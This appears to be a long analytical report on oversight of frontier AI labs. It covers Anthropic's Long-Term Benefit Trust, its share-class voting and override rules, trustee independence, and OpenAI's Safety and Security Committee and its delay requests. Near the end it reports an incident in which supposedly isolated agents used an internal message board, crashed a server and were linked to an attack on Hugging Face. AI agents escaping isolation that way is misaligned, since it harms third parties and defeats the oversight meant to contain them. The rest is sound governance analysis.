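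Delaware law also makes it hard to override the trust by amending the charter. A class of shares generally gets its own vote on an amendment that would harm its rights, and the trust holds the only Class T share, so it could refuse. Shareholders seeking to overrule unwilling trustees would more naturally use the trust agreement to change their instructions or replace them. If that agreement used the same thresholds as the charter, as Morley and colleagues' account implies, shareholders would have needed 85% of the votes, or the three separate majorities, to overrule the trustees just before the listing.

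### The founders' share and the employees' shares

The listing added two classes of shares that carry votes but no claim on profits. Founder LLC's single Class F share keeps its 50.1% of the general vote no matter how many new shares Anthropic sells.

Inside Founder LLC, each co-founder has one vote, and a majority normally decides how to vote the Class F share, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Some decisions need more than a majority. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F vote generally follows the split among the Class A shares, the ordinary shares that the public buys, provided there is a quorum. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore can't direct the 50.1% alone.

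The founders can vote their own Class A shares separately. Financial Express puts each founder's personal holding at 1.6% of the total vote after the offering, or about 11% for all seven. If they agree, they have roughly 61% of the general vote.

Class E shares go to employees other than the co-founders. Anthropic says in its prospectus that they carry votes "only on certain limited matters." According to thezvi, the number an employee gets depends almost entirely on how many Anthropic shares they have pledged to charity.

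The founders' 61% of the general vote is not enough on its own to end the trust, because the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment, according to Libnanews. But thezvi concluded from the October prospectus that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust.

That conclusion rests on one reader's account, but it fits the rest of the structure. Anthropic has always wanted someone to be able to correct the trustees, and a vote on the trust would explain why the company created shares with no economic rights and few other uses. It is reasonable to assume that founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but that founders alone cannot.

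Outside investors seem to have lost power since Anthropic's listing. Shortly before the company filed to list, Fried and Reiter, the Harvard critics of "mission guardians," argued that a supermajority of investors could end the trust and remove its directors (reported in Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). All the Class A shares together now carry 49.9% of the general vote, and the founders hold more than a fifth of those votes. Outside investors could not win even a simple majority of the general vote unless Founder LLC joined them or failed to agree on its own vote.

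### An attempt to end the trust's powers

Suppose the trustees replace two directors to keep the hacking-capable model off the market, and some founders want to end the trust's powers in response.

An attempt to end the trust would start with Founder LLC, where four of the seven co-founders could outvote the other three on an ordinary decision. Ending the trust is not an ordinary decision, so it may need a larger majority.

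Anthropic's leaders would also need the support of employees who hold Class E shares. Those who joined early and pledged a lot would probably have the most votes, and they may care more about the mission than a typical shareholder does. However, the request would come from the people who run their company, and most of these employees probably own shares that would gain from the release. OpenAI's staff sided with Altman in 2023, so a similar alliance is plausible.

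If thezvi is right, Anthropic's founders could overrule or dissolve the trust without anyone else's agreement. They would not need the trustees' consent, since an override exists for cases where the trustees refuse. Amazon and Google would have no say because they hold non-voting Class N shares, and the founders would not need the public's votes.

This would probably be easier than reaching the old 85% supermajority. If Anthropic had kept that threshold and counted the Class F share toward it, the founders' 61% would have been 24 points short. They would have needed about three-fifths of all the other Class A votes, many of them held by people with no connection to the company.

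An override may need some directors' agreement, depending on how it works. If it requires a charter amendment, under Delaware law the board must propose the amendment before shareholders vote on it. That takes at least four of the seven directors, including at least one of the trust's directors, whom the trustees could replace before the board votes. If the founders and employees could instead change or end the trust agreement, the board might not be involved. The second route seems more likely, because loops found no override in the charter.

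The trustees would keep their powers until the founders succeeded. They could elect directors willing to dismiss the chief executive, although the seat that thezvi called "trickier" might slow them down. A dismissal could also affect Founder LLC, because founders can lose their membership if they are removed for "cause", quit, die or sell too many shares, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A board chosen by the trust might be able to shrink the group that can overrule the trust, but it would need a better reason than a disagreement about a release.

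### When the founders' share lapses

Founder LLC's power ends if it has fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. A 450-day transition then begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. According to The Straits Times, the founders' "successors" also count, which could delay the end of Founder LLC's power until well beyond the careers of the seven current founders.

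Until then, each departure leaves fewer people in control of the 50.1%. If three founders remained and the majority rule still applied, two of them could direct the Class F vote.

The employees' Class E shares expire at the same time as the Class F share, so founders and employees would then lose their combined power over the trust. The trust would keep its seats, Class A shareholders would elect the other directors, and the board would move to staggered terms. In thezvi's view, the trust will "run Anthropic" once enough founders have left. If so, it would be strongest after its designers had left and could no longer correct it.

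The trust might not last. According to The Standard, the prospectus covers what happens if the Class T share goes away, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change." Even if the share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. But those provisions leave directors a great deal of discretion, so they would be a weak substitute for trustees who could remove a director.

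### Who can take the trustees to court

Under the trust agreement, the company and large, long-standing shareholders can also sue the trustees. Unlike an override, which changes the trust's rules, a lawsuit asks a court to make the trustees follow the existing ones.

A writer at AI Lab Watch at first suspected that this clause gave Anthropic and its shareholders an easy way to subvert the trust. In a later comment, the writer reported that an independent person had called it a normal feature of Delaware law that matters only if the trust breaks its rules. The writer welcomed this but had not verified it.

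The rules leave room for argument because the trustees' purpose includes shareholders' interests. If the trustees removed two directors to stop a profitable release, the company could claim that they had ignored those interests. It might well lose, but the trustees would have to spend time defending themselves, and the prospect of a lawsuit might make them more cautious.

Trustees who do too little face much less legal risk. If they let a dangerous release through, or leave a board seat empty for months, only the company and its large shareholders can sue, and they are the parties most likely to have profited. A mission-minded investor with a big enough stake might still sue.

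The agreement measures shareholders' holdings in "equity." *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google's at 13.4%, before counting extra shares that the banks running the offering could buy. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no general votes, but they are equity, so unless the trust agreement excludes them, the two companies might be able to sue trustees whom they cannot vote to overrule.

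### Is the trust powerless?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on AI Lab Watch, is the best-known case against the trust. Its author had not yet seen the charter. Anthropic had confirmed that shareholders could overrule the trustees but had not published the thresholds, and Amazon and Google might hold enough shares to make a supermajority easy to reach. The author took Anthropic's secrecy as a sign that the details would look bad, and argued that the threat of being overruled could be enough to keep the trustees from opposing shareholders.

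Jesse Fried, one of the two Harvard critics, describes the same effect and approves of it. He told Gioino that the power to end the trust "puts a constraint on the guardians, because they don't want to be thrown out." He expects trustees to push the company in a direction but back off if investors strongly object. If he is right, the trust could still win minor disputes but would tend to give way when a great deal of money was at stake, and Anthropic says it created the trust for those cases.

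Somebody should be able to correct Anthropic's trustees. They choose their own successors, so a group that became incompetent or captured could otherwise control most of the board indefinitely. AI Lab Watch did not claim that the trust should have as much power as possible, and conceded that other groups might need to step in if the trust collapsed or did something illegitimate. But founders and employees are an odd choice for this role, because the founders include the managers whom the trust is supposed to check, and both groups own shares. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, but at the offering price each would still keep around $4 billion.

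The rising thresholds answered the critics well in 2024. After a study of who held the shares, an AI Lab Watch post tentatively called the threshold "super reasonable." It is less clear that the thresholds answer the critics now. Under the old rules, an override needed either 85% of the votes or the separate agreement of founders, Series A investors and other investors. If founders and employees can now override the trust together, outside investors, some of whom might have defended it, have lost their say. *What should I say publicly about accountability*, a 2026 forum post by a business ethics professor, called the trust the best mechanism left for holding founders to their mission but warned that founder control might surpass it after the listing.

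The non-voting shares are a much better safeguard against Amazon and Google. Together the two companies own about 28% of Anthropic's stock and have no vote on general matters. But Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon and Google sold their stakes after the founders' share had lapsed, the buyers could have a large say in electing the three directors the trust does not choose.

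## Who sits on these boards, and who chooses them?

Anthropic's founders and employees can probably overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), so it is a check on them only if the trustees are willing to risk a conflict with them. Their willingness depends on who they are, how they got the job and what they would lose in a conflict. The same questions apply to the directors on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

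### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year of searching and interviewing. Anthropic said it had looked for thoughtfulness, strong character and a deep understanding of AI's risks and benefits. Since then the trustees have elected new members themselves, for one-year terms. Morley and colleagues compare this to a hospital's directors appointing their successors.

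The trustees consult the company about each choice but don't need its consent. The founders are still close to the process. Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, said when he joined that "my conversations with Dario, Daniela, and the LTBT team" had shown him how seriously the company took the challenges ahead (Anthropic). Candidates have good reason to meet the people they would oversee, but these meetings also let the founders assess the candidates, and a founder's objection that someone would be hard to work with may be enough to block an appointment without a formal veto.

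Nine people have served as Anthropic trustees so far. The most recent appointee is the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs (Kahn, 2026).

| Trustee | Field, and main job on joining | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Global health; head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | September 2023 | |
| Jason Matheny | Security and technology policy; head of the RAND Corporation | September 2023 | December 2023 |
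| Paul Christiano | AI safety research; founder of the Alignment Research Center | September 2023 | April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Global development; head of Evidence Action | September 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Effective altruism; interim head of Effective Ventures US | September 2023 | January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | National security; head of the Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | |
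| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and public policy; head of the Carnegie Endowment | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics; Brookings Institution fellow, former Federal Reserve chair | July 2026 | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physics; Harvard professor | October 2026 | |

The trust has five seats, but it has not had five trustees since Matheny left in December 2023. It had three from April 2024 to June 2025, and during that time it gained the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's board. If the trustees decide by majority, two people could have chosen most of the board. The number fell to three twice in 2026, from January to July and from August to October. One trustee seat was still empty after Stubbs joined.

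### The directors the trust has elected

The trust has been slow to fill its seats on the company's board as well.

| Director | Background | Joined | How long the trust had been free to fill a seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder of the software company Confluent | May 2024 (left May 2026) | About 8 months |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | About 10 months |
| Chris Liddell | Former Trump White House official | February 2026 | About 15 months |
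| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis | April 2026 | Not clear |

Liddell's place in the table is an inference. Anthropic announced his appointment without making clear who had chosen him, and loops concluded by elimination that it must have been the trust. loops also presumes that Kreps left because of a conflict of interest.

A long search can be a careful one, and an unsuitable director is worse than a vacancy, but the delays left the trust for most of the time without the majority it could have elected from November 2024. Its directors outnumbered the others for only a few weeks in spring 2026, between Narasimhan's arrival and Kreps's departure. The trust still had not replaced Kreps in early October.

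Anthropic's stock market listing made one board seat harder to fill. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust now elects three directors by itself and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent before that director can join or be removed. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried describes the committee as founder-controlled in the Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). He thinks the changes "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally altering how the company is governed.

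Young companies often have a director whom founders and investors both accept, and who can be a useful swing vote. At Anthropic, though, the trust's majority depends on that person, the seventh director. If the seventh director sided with the managers over the hacking-capable model, the trustees could not remove them unless a committee that includes Anthropic's president agreed.

### OpenAI's two boards

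The SSC is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so its members are Foundation directors, and the directors choose their own successors. In September 2024 OpenAI named four members: Zico Kolter as chair; Adam D'Angelo of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who used to run the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Paul Christiano, who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees, joined in September 2026. If nobody has left, the committee has five members.

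Three of the five people who can halt a release are also directors of OpenAI PBC, the commercial company that would make it. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, are not. The overlap is larger on the Foundation's full board, where nine of the eleven members are also directors of OpenAI PBC.

OpenAI had promised California and Delaware that, within a year of the October 2025 restructuring, at least one Foundation director besides Kolter would sit only on the Foundation's board. Christiano joined about seven weeks before the deadline. Stokel-Walker reported that he also attends the PBC's board as a non-voting observer. An observer is not a director, and the same agreements let Kolter observe while requiring him to stay off the PBC's board, so Christiano's appointment seems to meet the promise. The two boards still overlap almost as much as before, because the promise required only one more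 separate director.

One argument for sharing directors is that they know what the company is doing. The board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 often lacked that knowledge. But Kolter has the right to observe the PBC's board, and nothing obvious prevents the Foundation from asking for the same right for more of its members, which weakens the argument.

On paper, directors who sit on both boards have the same duty in each role on safety questions, where they may consider only the mission. The roles conflict more when the Foundation has to bargain with the PBC or pay for something the PBC might otherwise have paid for. In June 2026, for example, the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain, the coalition that monitors OpenAI's promises, noted that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be contributing as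 companies. If the PBC would otherwise have contributed, the Foundation saved it that expense.

The agreements with the two states require the shared directors to take annual training on their separate duties. The PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers deliver the training. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyer.

### Shares, pay and donations

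Companies use "independent" in several senses, and the easiest to check is that a person owns no shares. According to Anthropic's announcement, its trustees hold no equity, take no share of profits and are paid "only for their time and service." The announcement doesn't state the amount, and a large enough fee would also give trustees a financial interest in keeping their seats. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust agreement and a document on directors' pay among the exhibits to the company's October prospectus.

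The ban on shares applies to the trustees but not to the directors they elect. A trustee with no financial stake may therefore rely on a director who would gain financially from a release that both of them are worried about.

The ban also doesn't cover donations. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company has said it will put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which Kahn reports will give money to philanthropic organizations. At the price of the November offering, 5% would be worth more than $50 billion. All four current trustees work for institutions that raise donations: a health charity, two think tanks and a university. No conflict of interest has been documented, but one is possible, and a rule against gifts to trustees' employers would prevent it.

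By contrast, OpenAI's Foundation directors know that a delayed release could cost the Foundation billions of dollars for grants, even if they hold no shares.

### Customers on the board

In July 2026 OpenAI added two people to both of its boards: David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY. Not For Private Gain objects that both companies are significant enough customers that OpenAI profiles them on its website. It also argues that most of OpenAI's directors are entangled with the business, either because they run companies that buy from OpenAI or because they hold interests in the sector. D'Angelo, for example, runs Quora, whose Poe service sells access to models from OpenAI and its competitors.

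OpenAI has promised that a majority of the PBC's directors will be independent. The board itself decides whether an outside relationship compromises a director. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so OpenAI easily meets its promise under a narrow definition that excludes only employees, but it might not under the coalition's broader definition.

A customer's interest probably distorts some safety decisions more than others. A bank has good reason to fear a model that is good at breaking into computer systems, so a banker might be unusually cautious about releasing one to the public. But he might be too relaxed about a private release to selected firms if his own were among them. He also may not want to quarrel with a supplier whose software his staff use every day. He could stay on the board and sit out the votes that affect his company. OpenAI has not published the details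 of its conflict of interest policy, so outsiders can't check whether it would require him to sit out those votes.

Financial Express reports that a majority of Anthropic's directors are independent, as are all the members of its audit and compensation committees. "Independent" here follows a stock exchange's definition of ties to the company, and doesn't indicate whether the directors' businesses buy Claude.

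### Friends, colleagues and future employers

Social ties are harder to rule out, because few people worried about advanced AI early on and many of them knew each other. Before Christiano became a trustee, he wrote a well-known 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who both later co-founded Anthropic. He had also worked at OpenAI, whose Foundation he now helps to run. A rule against past ties would exclude him from both roles, yet he is one of the few members of either body with an established record of research on the risks they are supposed to guard against.

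Kevin Frazier, the Texas law professor, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help to preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. It can do both. Trustees who share the founders' beliefs will defend those beliefs against investors, which is much of the trust's purpose, but they are less well placed to notice when the founders themselves have drifted from them.

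The clearest problem with the trust's independence arose when a trustee took a job at Anthropic. Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, became a trustee in January 2026. At the time, Anthropic (2026) said he planned to return to Stanford that summer to run two academic programs. Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief* reported that in August he instead became the company's first chief global affairs officer, reporting to Daniela Amodei. He left the trust after less than seven months to take the job.

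Nothing in the public record suggests that Cuéllar did anything improper, and a company looking for someone to deal with governments would naturally think of him. But his move shows the remaining trustees that they too might be hired by Anthropic. Any who would like that have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, since an executive's job can pay far more than a trustee's. Public officials often have to wait before joining a company they have regulated. A one-year wait would have kept Cuéllar from taking this job, and would make the trust's ban on owning shares much more convincing.

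Bernanke's role raises a milder version of the same concern. Anthropic said that he would "lend his insight to our economic research" as well as serve as a trustee. Working with the staff is a good way to learn what the company is doing, but it also makes him a colleague of people he is supposed to oversee.

### The ability to refuse

A person can pass all of these tests and still defer to management. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley held no shares in OpenAI and were willing to dismiss its chief executive, but most boards never face such a decision, and none of Anthropic's trustees has faced one in public.

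Governors of the Federal Reserve serve for 14 years, partly so that a president cannot punish them by declining to reappoint them. Bernanke, who used to lead the Fed, now has a one-year term as a trustee, which his fellow trustees can choose to renew. The company has no vote on renewal, so trustees depend on each other more than on the managers to keep their seats. Short terms also make it easy to drop a trustee who has stopped doing the work. But a trustee who opposed the company would need the other trustees' support within months, and the company could share its views with them before they voted.

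Reputation probably protects trustees' independence better than the rules do. Bernanke, for example, has a Nobel Prize and a long career behind him, and doesn't need Anthropic's approval. If he resigned in protest, it would make headlines around the world. Anthropic already benefits from his reputation, though, while a protest resignation remains hypothetical.

At OpenAI, Kolter and Christiano seem to be the members of the Safety and Security Committee best able to refuse, because they have other work in the field and no seat on the PBC board. The other members are also PBC directors, so they might be asked to support in that role something they would have to refuse as committee members. The committee belongs to the Foundation's board, which can normally decide who serves on it, and nine of the eleven people deciding would be PBC directors.

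### Where the safety specialists went

Some people worried about AI risk complain that the trust has shifted from AI safety specialists toward figures from security, law and economics. The list of trustees partly supports this. The trust never had many specialists. Christiano was the only technical AI safety researcher among the first five trustees, although Matheny had worked on AI policy for years, and the other three came from charities. But the trust has had no specialists since Christiano left in April 2024, and the trustees have filled four vacancies without appointing one.

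The trust's membership doesn't fit Anthropic's own description. The company told investors in October that it intended the trust to have "expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise." Fontaine, Bernanke and Shah cover the last three fairly well. Stubbs, the physicist, comes closest to covering AI safety. He led Harvard's science division, belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defense, and has written about how to make research reproducible when AI models answer the same question differently. He could follow an argument about test results, but he has not spent his career on how models deceive their testers or escape their controls.

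Anthropic's case for choosing trustees from varied fields is that AI will change much more than technology. When Cuéllar joined, Shah said that the trust needed people who understood AI's role in competition between nations, and Bernanke's field bears on what happens to workers. A better argument is that the trust's main power is to choose directors, and it doesn't run tests or approve releases. A former central banker may be better than a machine learning researcher at judging whether someone will stand up to a chief executive. The trustees can ask the company for outside technical help when they need it.

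That argument would be stronger if the trustees had used their power to put a specialist on the board, but they chose executives and a former White House official. Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025) quotes Shah's reasons for choosing Hastings: his leadership experience, his philanthropy and his commitment to AI's "societal challenges." These are good qualities in a director, but as of October 2026 the only person on Anthropic's board who had worked as an AI researcher was Dario Amodei. If the directors disagreed about whether a model's hacking results were alarming, the expert among them would be the chief executive whose release they were judging.

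OpenAI has the opposite mixture. Its safety committee includes two AI researchers but overlaps far more with the company. Anthropic could improve its own mixture more easily, since the trust had an empty seat in late October and its rules don't prevent the trustees from filling it with someone who tests models for a living.

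## What can outsiders see of the boards' work?

Anyone can look up who sits on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), but it is much harder to find out what the members have asked for, how they voted and whether managers listened. The table shows the situation in early December 2026. "Register" means an office that gives documents to anyone who asks, such as Delaware's, which keeps company charters, or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator.

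| | Anthropic's LTBT | OpenAI's SSC |
|---|---|---|
| Founding documents | Charter: register. Trust agreement: register, since October 2026. Voting agreement: secret, if still in force | Agreements with the two states: published. Commercial company's charter: register. Board resolution and contract that define the SSC's authority: secret |
| Members | Published | Published |
| Pay | Principle published, amount not announced | Register (the Foundation's tax return) |
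| Meetings | Secret | Secret |
| Votes | Secret, except for the resulting appointments | Secret, except for two formal requests to delay a model |
| Advice | Secret, except for what the trustees write in a yearly report | Secret |
| Disagreements | Secret | Secret, except that the chair testified to meeting no pushback |

American charities must make their tax returns public, which list each director's pay, but the OpenAI Foundation's return for 2026 may not appear until November 2027.

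### How the trust agreement became public

Delaware sells copies of company charters, and AI Lab Watch obtained Anthropic's that way in 2024. The charter covered the trust's shares, but the rules for trustees were in the trust agreement, which the state does not hold. Anthropic's outside lawyers, Morley and colleagues, had described those rules in 2023 but did not give the size of the supermajority that could change them.

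On October 7, 2026, loops wrote that the trust agreement and the voting agreement were still not public and that the trust had no duty to file anything about itself. Two weeks later, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article published in German by Bilanz, described the trust as able to block important decisions under undisclosed terms. That goes further than the prospectus cover, which mentions only the power to elect and remove directors. The article may refer to blocking decisions through those directors, but its readers could not check.

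Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26 with 33 exhibits, which anyone can read on the SEC's website. According to Rijo, they include the trust agreement, the founders' agreement and five charter and bylaw documents. He lists a stockholders' agreement but nothing called a voting agreement. Startups usually end their voting agreements when they go public, so Anthropic's may have lapsed. If it remains in force, outsiders still can't tell whether it commits the trust to appointing particular people.

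The filing let outsiders work out who could overrule the trust, which they had been asking for three years. thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together could do so. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that dissolving the trust takes all seven co-founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights. The two accounts don't quite match, but readers can now compare both with the agreement.

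The exhibits also contain arrangements that outsiders had little reason to suspect. Rijo found two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities, and a rule that employees lose their special voting shares if they go to work for a competitor. That rule matters because employees who hold these shares may have a say in whether to overrule the trust.

Anthropic's earlier drafts of the prospectus are also on the SEC's register. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared all seven versions and found no founder share in the first, under which the trust had control. A later draft added the share that gives the founders 50.1% of the general vote. The drafts therefore show that the founders gained this power while the company was preparing to list, but not whether the company consulted the trustees or what the trustees said. Legal 500 expected the SEC's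 comments on the drafts to become public some weeks later, and these may show whether the regulator asked about the trust.

### What a listed company must report

Anthropic now has the same reporting duties as other public companies. It must generally tell the SEC within four business days when a director joins or leaves, and describe any arrangement under which someone else chose the new director. Outsiders could only infer that the trust chose Chris Liddell in February 2026, but a filing for a similar appointment today should name the trust.

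Every year the company must also disclose what it pays its directors, how often the board met and which directors it considers independent. It must name any director who missed more than a quarter of their meetings, so the public will know if any of the trust's directors did.

The SEC wrote these rules for directors and executives, not for trustees. If a director resigned over the release of the hacking-capable model, and Anthropic's executives knew that was the reason, the company would have to describe the disagreement and file any letter the director had sent about it. If a trustee resigned for the same reason, the rules would not require Anthropic to explain why, and they do not plainly cover the trustees' meetings, votes or advice. It is less clear whether Anthropic must file later changes to the trust agreement, although it would probably have to disclose a change that mattered to investors.

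### What the trustees tell the public

Anthropic announces new trustees, but departures have been easier to miss. Anthropic reported in a public note that Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano had left. A commenter under *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* welcomed the disclosure but said the news had not become well known. In January 2026, Anthropic reported two more departures in its announcement that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was joining.

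According to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*, Anthropic's trust advises the company's leaders on major decisions about AI's risks and its effects on society. That advice is private, so outsiders can't compare it with what the leaders did.

The trustees' best opportunity to speak publicly is Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). The company plans to publish one every year, although Delaware law requires only a report to shareholders every two years, which need not be public. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that Anthropic has made significant progress on its charter but that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith."

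In most of the report, the company assesses itself against five goals it chose, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* said that Anthropic's structure leaves it wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society. The trustees have about two pages at the end for commentary. They could use this space each year to explain what they asked for and whether they got it, but nothing seems to oblige them to mention a dispute. DeepMind's health reviewers had a stronger position because they published their own report and the company had no say in its contents.

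### What OpenAI has published about its committee

OpenAI made 20 public concessions in its agreements with California and Delaware, by the count of the coalition Not For Private Gain. But it has not published two of the documents that put them into effect, the board resolution and the contract that define the SSC's authority. The coalition points out that OpenAI could settle what the committee may approve by releasing the contract's wording.

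The public learned of the SSC's two formal requests for a delay because its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial. He said he had met no pushback, but Not For Private Gain notes that the public still doesn't know when or why the committee made them.

The agreements with the states also require OpenAI PBC to publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026. It is unclear whether OpenAI met that date or what it has disclosed in the report about the SSC. As the coalition describes the requirement, OpenAI might satisfy it without mentioning the committee.

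In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to cover eight subjects in that first report:

- what counts as a "safety and security" decision
- how and when the SSC has used its authority
- what staff, money and access to models the SSC has received
- how the company told the SSC about safety incidents
- how people who sit on both boards handle their divided loyalties
- how OpenAI would keep its promise to stop competing with, and help, a safety-conscious project that was closer to AGI
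- whether the Foundation's control would survive a stock market listing
- how the PBC decides which of its directors are independent

If OpenAI named the model and month for each of the SSC's delays, readers could check each delay against the model's release date and its safeguards at launch to judge whether it had any effect. Tighter limits on the model after a delay would be good evidence that the committee had changed something. The evidence would be weaker if the model was unchanged, though the committee might have used the time to satisfy itself that the model was safe. Readers could also see whether the committee had delayed another model since Kolter testified.

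Safety incidents are the subject that matters most for deciding who was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. According to Not For Private Gain, agents that were supposed to be isolated had been using an internal message board since May 12. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required." The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched the server and resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7. It told the public about the attack on July 21.

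Nobody outside knows when the SSC first heard about any of this. If it knew before July 7 and did not object, it shares responsibility for the decision to resume. If it knew nothing until the attack, managers either kept the earlier incidents from it or had not understood how serious they were. The date of the committee's first briefing would largely show which of these happened.

The question about independent directors is easier to answer, because OpenAI only has to name them and state the standard it used. The agreements reserve three committees of the PBC's board for independent directors: audit and risk, compensation, and nominating and governance. A reader could compare the names with the customers profiled on OpenAI's website. If OpenAI counted David Vélez or Robin Vince, whose companies buy from it, as independent, the reader would know that the standard allows directors from customer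 companies.

Not For Private Gain also calls for specific figures on the SSC's staff and funding that readers can follow from year to year, rather than a general assurance that the committee has enough help.

### The case for secrecy

There are good reasons to keep some of this private. Managers who expect the public to read what they tell the trustees will probably tell them less. Explaining why the committee held back the hacking-capable model could show attackers what the model can do or which safeguard failed. Release dates and customers' names are useful to competitors.

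These reasons for secrecy apply much better to particular decisions than to a board's rules. A document that defines a committee's authority should not need to include customers' names or security flaws. The Oversight Board (2023), which reviews Meta's decisions about posts, has published its full trust agreement and amendments to it. In one amendment, Meta commits that it and its platforms "intend to follow" the board's individual content decisions, and because the text is public, readers can see that this is weaker than "will follow."

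A company can black out any secrets in a rulebook before publishing it. Anthropic redacted parts of its exhibits under an SEC rule that lets companies omit confidential details that are not material. For example, it published its financing agreement with Google but withheld the revenue targets on which some of the money depends. OpenAI could publish the SSC's contract in the same way.

Decisions are harder to publish, but publishing them after a delay solves much of the problem. The Federal Reserve's interest rate committee, which the Anthropic trustee Ben Bernanke chaired for eight years, announces its members' votes the same day. It publishes minutes after three weeks and full transcripts after five years. A safety committee could report each quarter how many releases it had held back, and give its reasons once the company had fixed the faults.

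Secrecy also has disadvantages for the companies. During the three years Anthropic kept its trust agreement private, some critics inferred that the terms must be weak. Others suggested that the terms might be strong enough to frighten investors who remembered OpenAI's 2023 crisis. Outsiders could not rule out either possibility.

This secrecy is also unfair to conscientious trustees, and it protects idle ones. The public can't tell whether the trustees persuaded Anthropic to withhold its Mythos model or never discussed it, so it can't give them credit or blame. That weakens the pressure on trustees, who are chosen partly for their reputations, because a failure that nobody can see is unlikely to damage those reputations. DeepMind never named the members of its ethics board, so their reputations were not at risk.

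A middle course is to let an official read what the public can't. California's attorney general already has the SSC's contract, and the office could use its regular meetings with OpenAI to check confidentially whether the company had respected the committee's decisions, provided OpenAI answered fully. Anthropic's trust has no such supervisor, so the public depends more on what the company and the trustees choose to publish.

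## Have these boards delayed or stopped the release of a model?

The clearest evidence that a trustee board has held up an AI model is brief court testimony from May 2026. Zico Kolter, chair of the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), said the committee had formally asked for a delay twice. OpenAI has slowed training and shelved a launch since then, but the committee's part in those decisions is unclear. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) cannot block a release, so its influence is even harder to establish.

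### ChatGPT and the GPT-4 test in India

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, the nonprofit's board had the right to manage the whole company. Robertson and Lopatto reported from the courtroom that Helen Toner, one of its directors, testified in the Musk trial that she learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter. She said she was not surprised, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things," and she took it as a sign that Altman did not want to help the board oversee the company.

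OpenAI's managers decided to release ChatGPT without asking the board, and at least one director learned of it only when the public did. The board might well have agreed if asked, because ChatGPT ran on a model from a family that developers could already pay to use, and OpenAI presented it as a research preview. The episode is therefore strong evidence that the board could not have stopped the release, but weak evidence that it would have wanted to.

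In the other episode from that period, Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 on users in India before the Deployment Safety Board had approved it. This joint Microsoft and OpenAI board reviewed models before release. Its members came from the two companies, so it was not a trustee board, but its job resembled the one the SSC has now.

Rosie Campbell, who used to work on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the model did not present a huge risk, but she was worried about the habit of skipping reviews. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful." A partner may find it just as easy to skip the review of a dangerous model.

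Toner also told the jury that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry," with no clear way to test whether they are safe. If she is right, a board needs to hear about any doubts the testers have before launch, as well as whether the model passed its tests.

### What Kolter told the court

Kolter testified on May 12, 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He added that "many other times" the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, and that this had also delayed the model.

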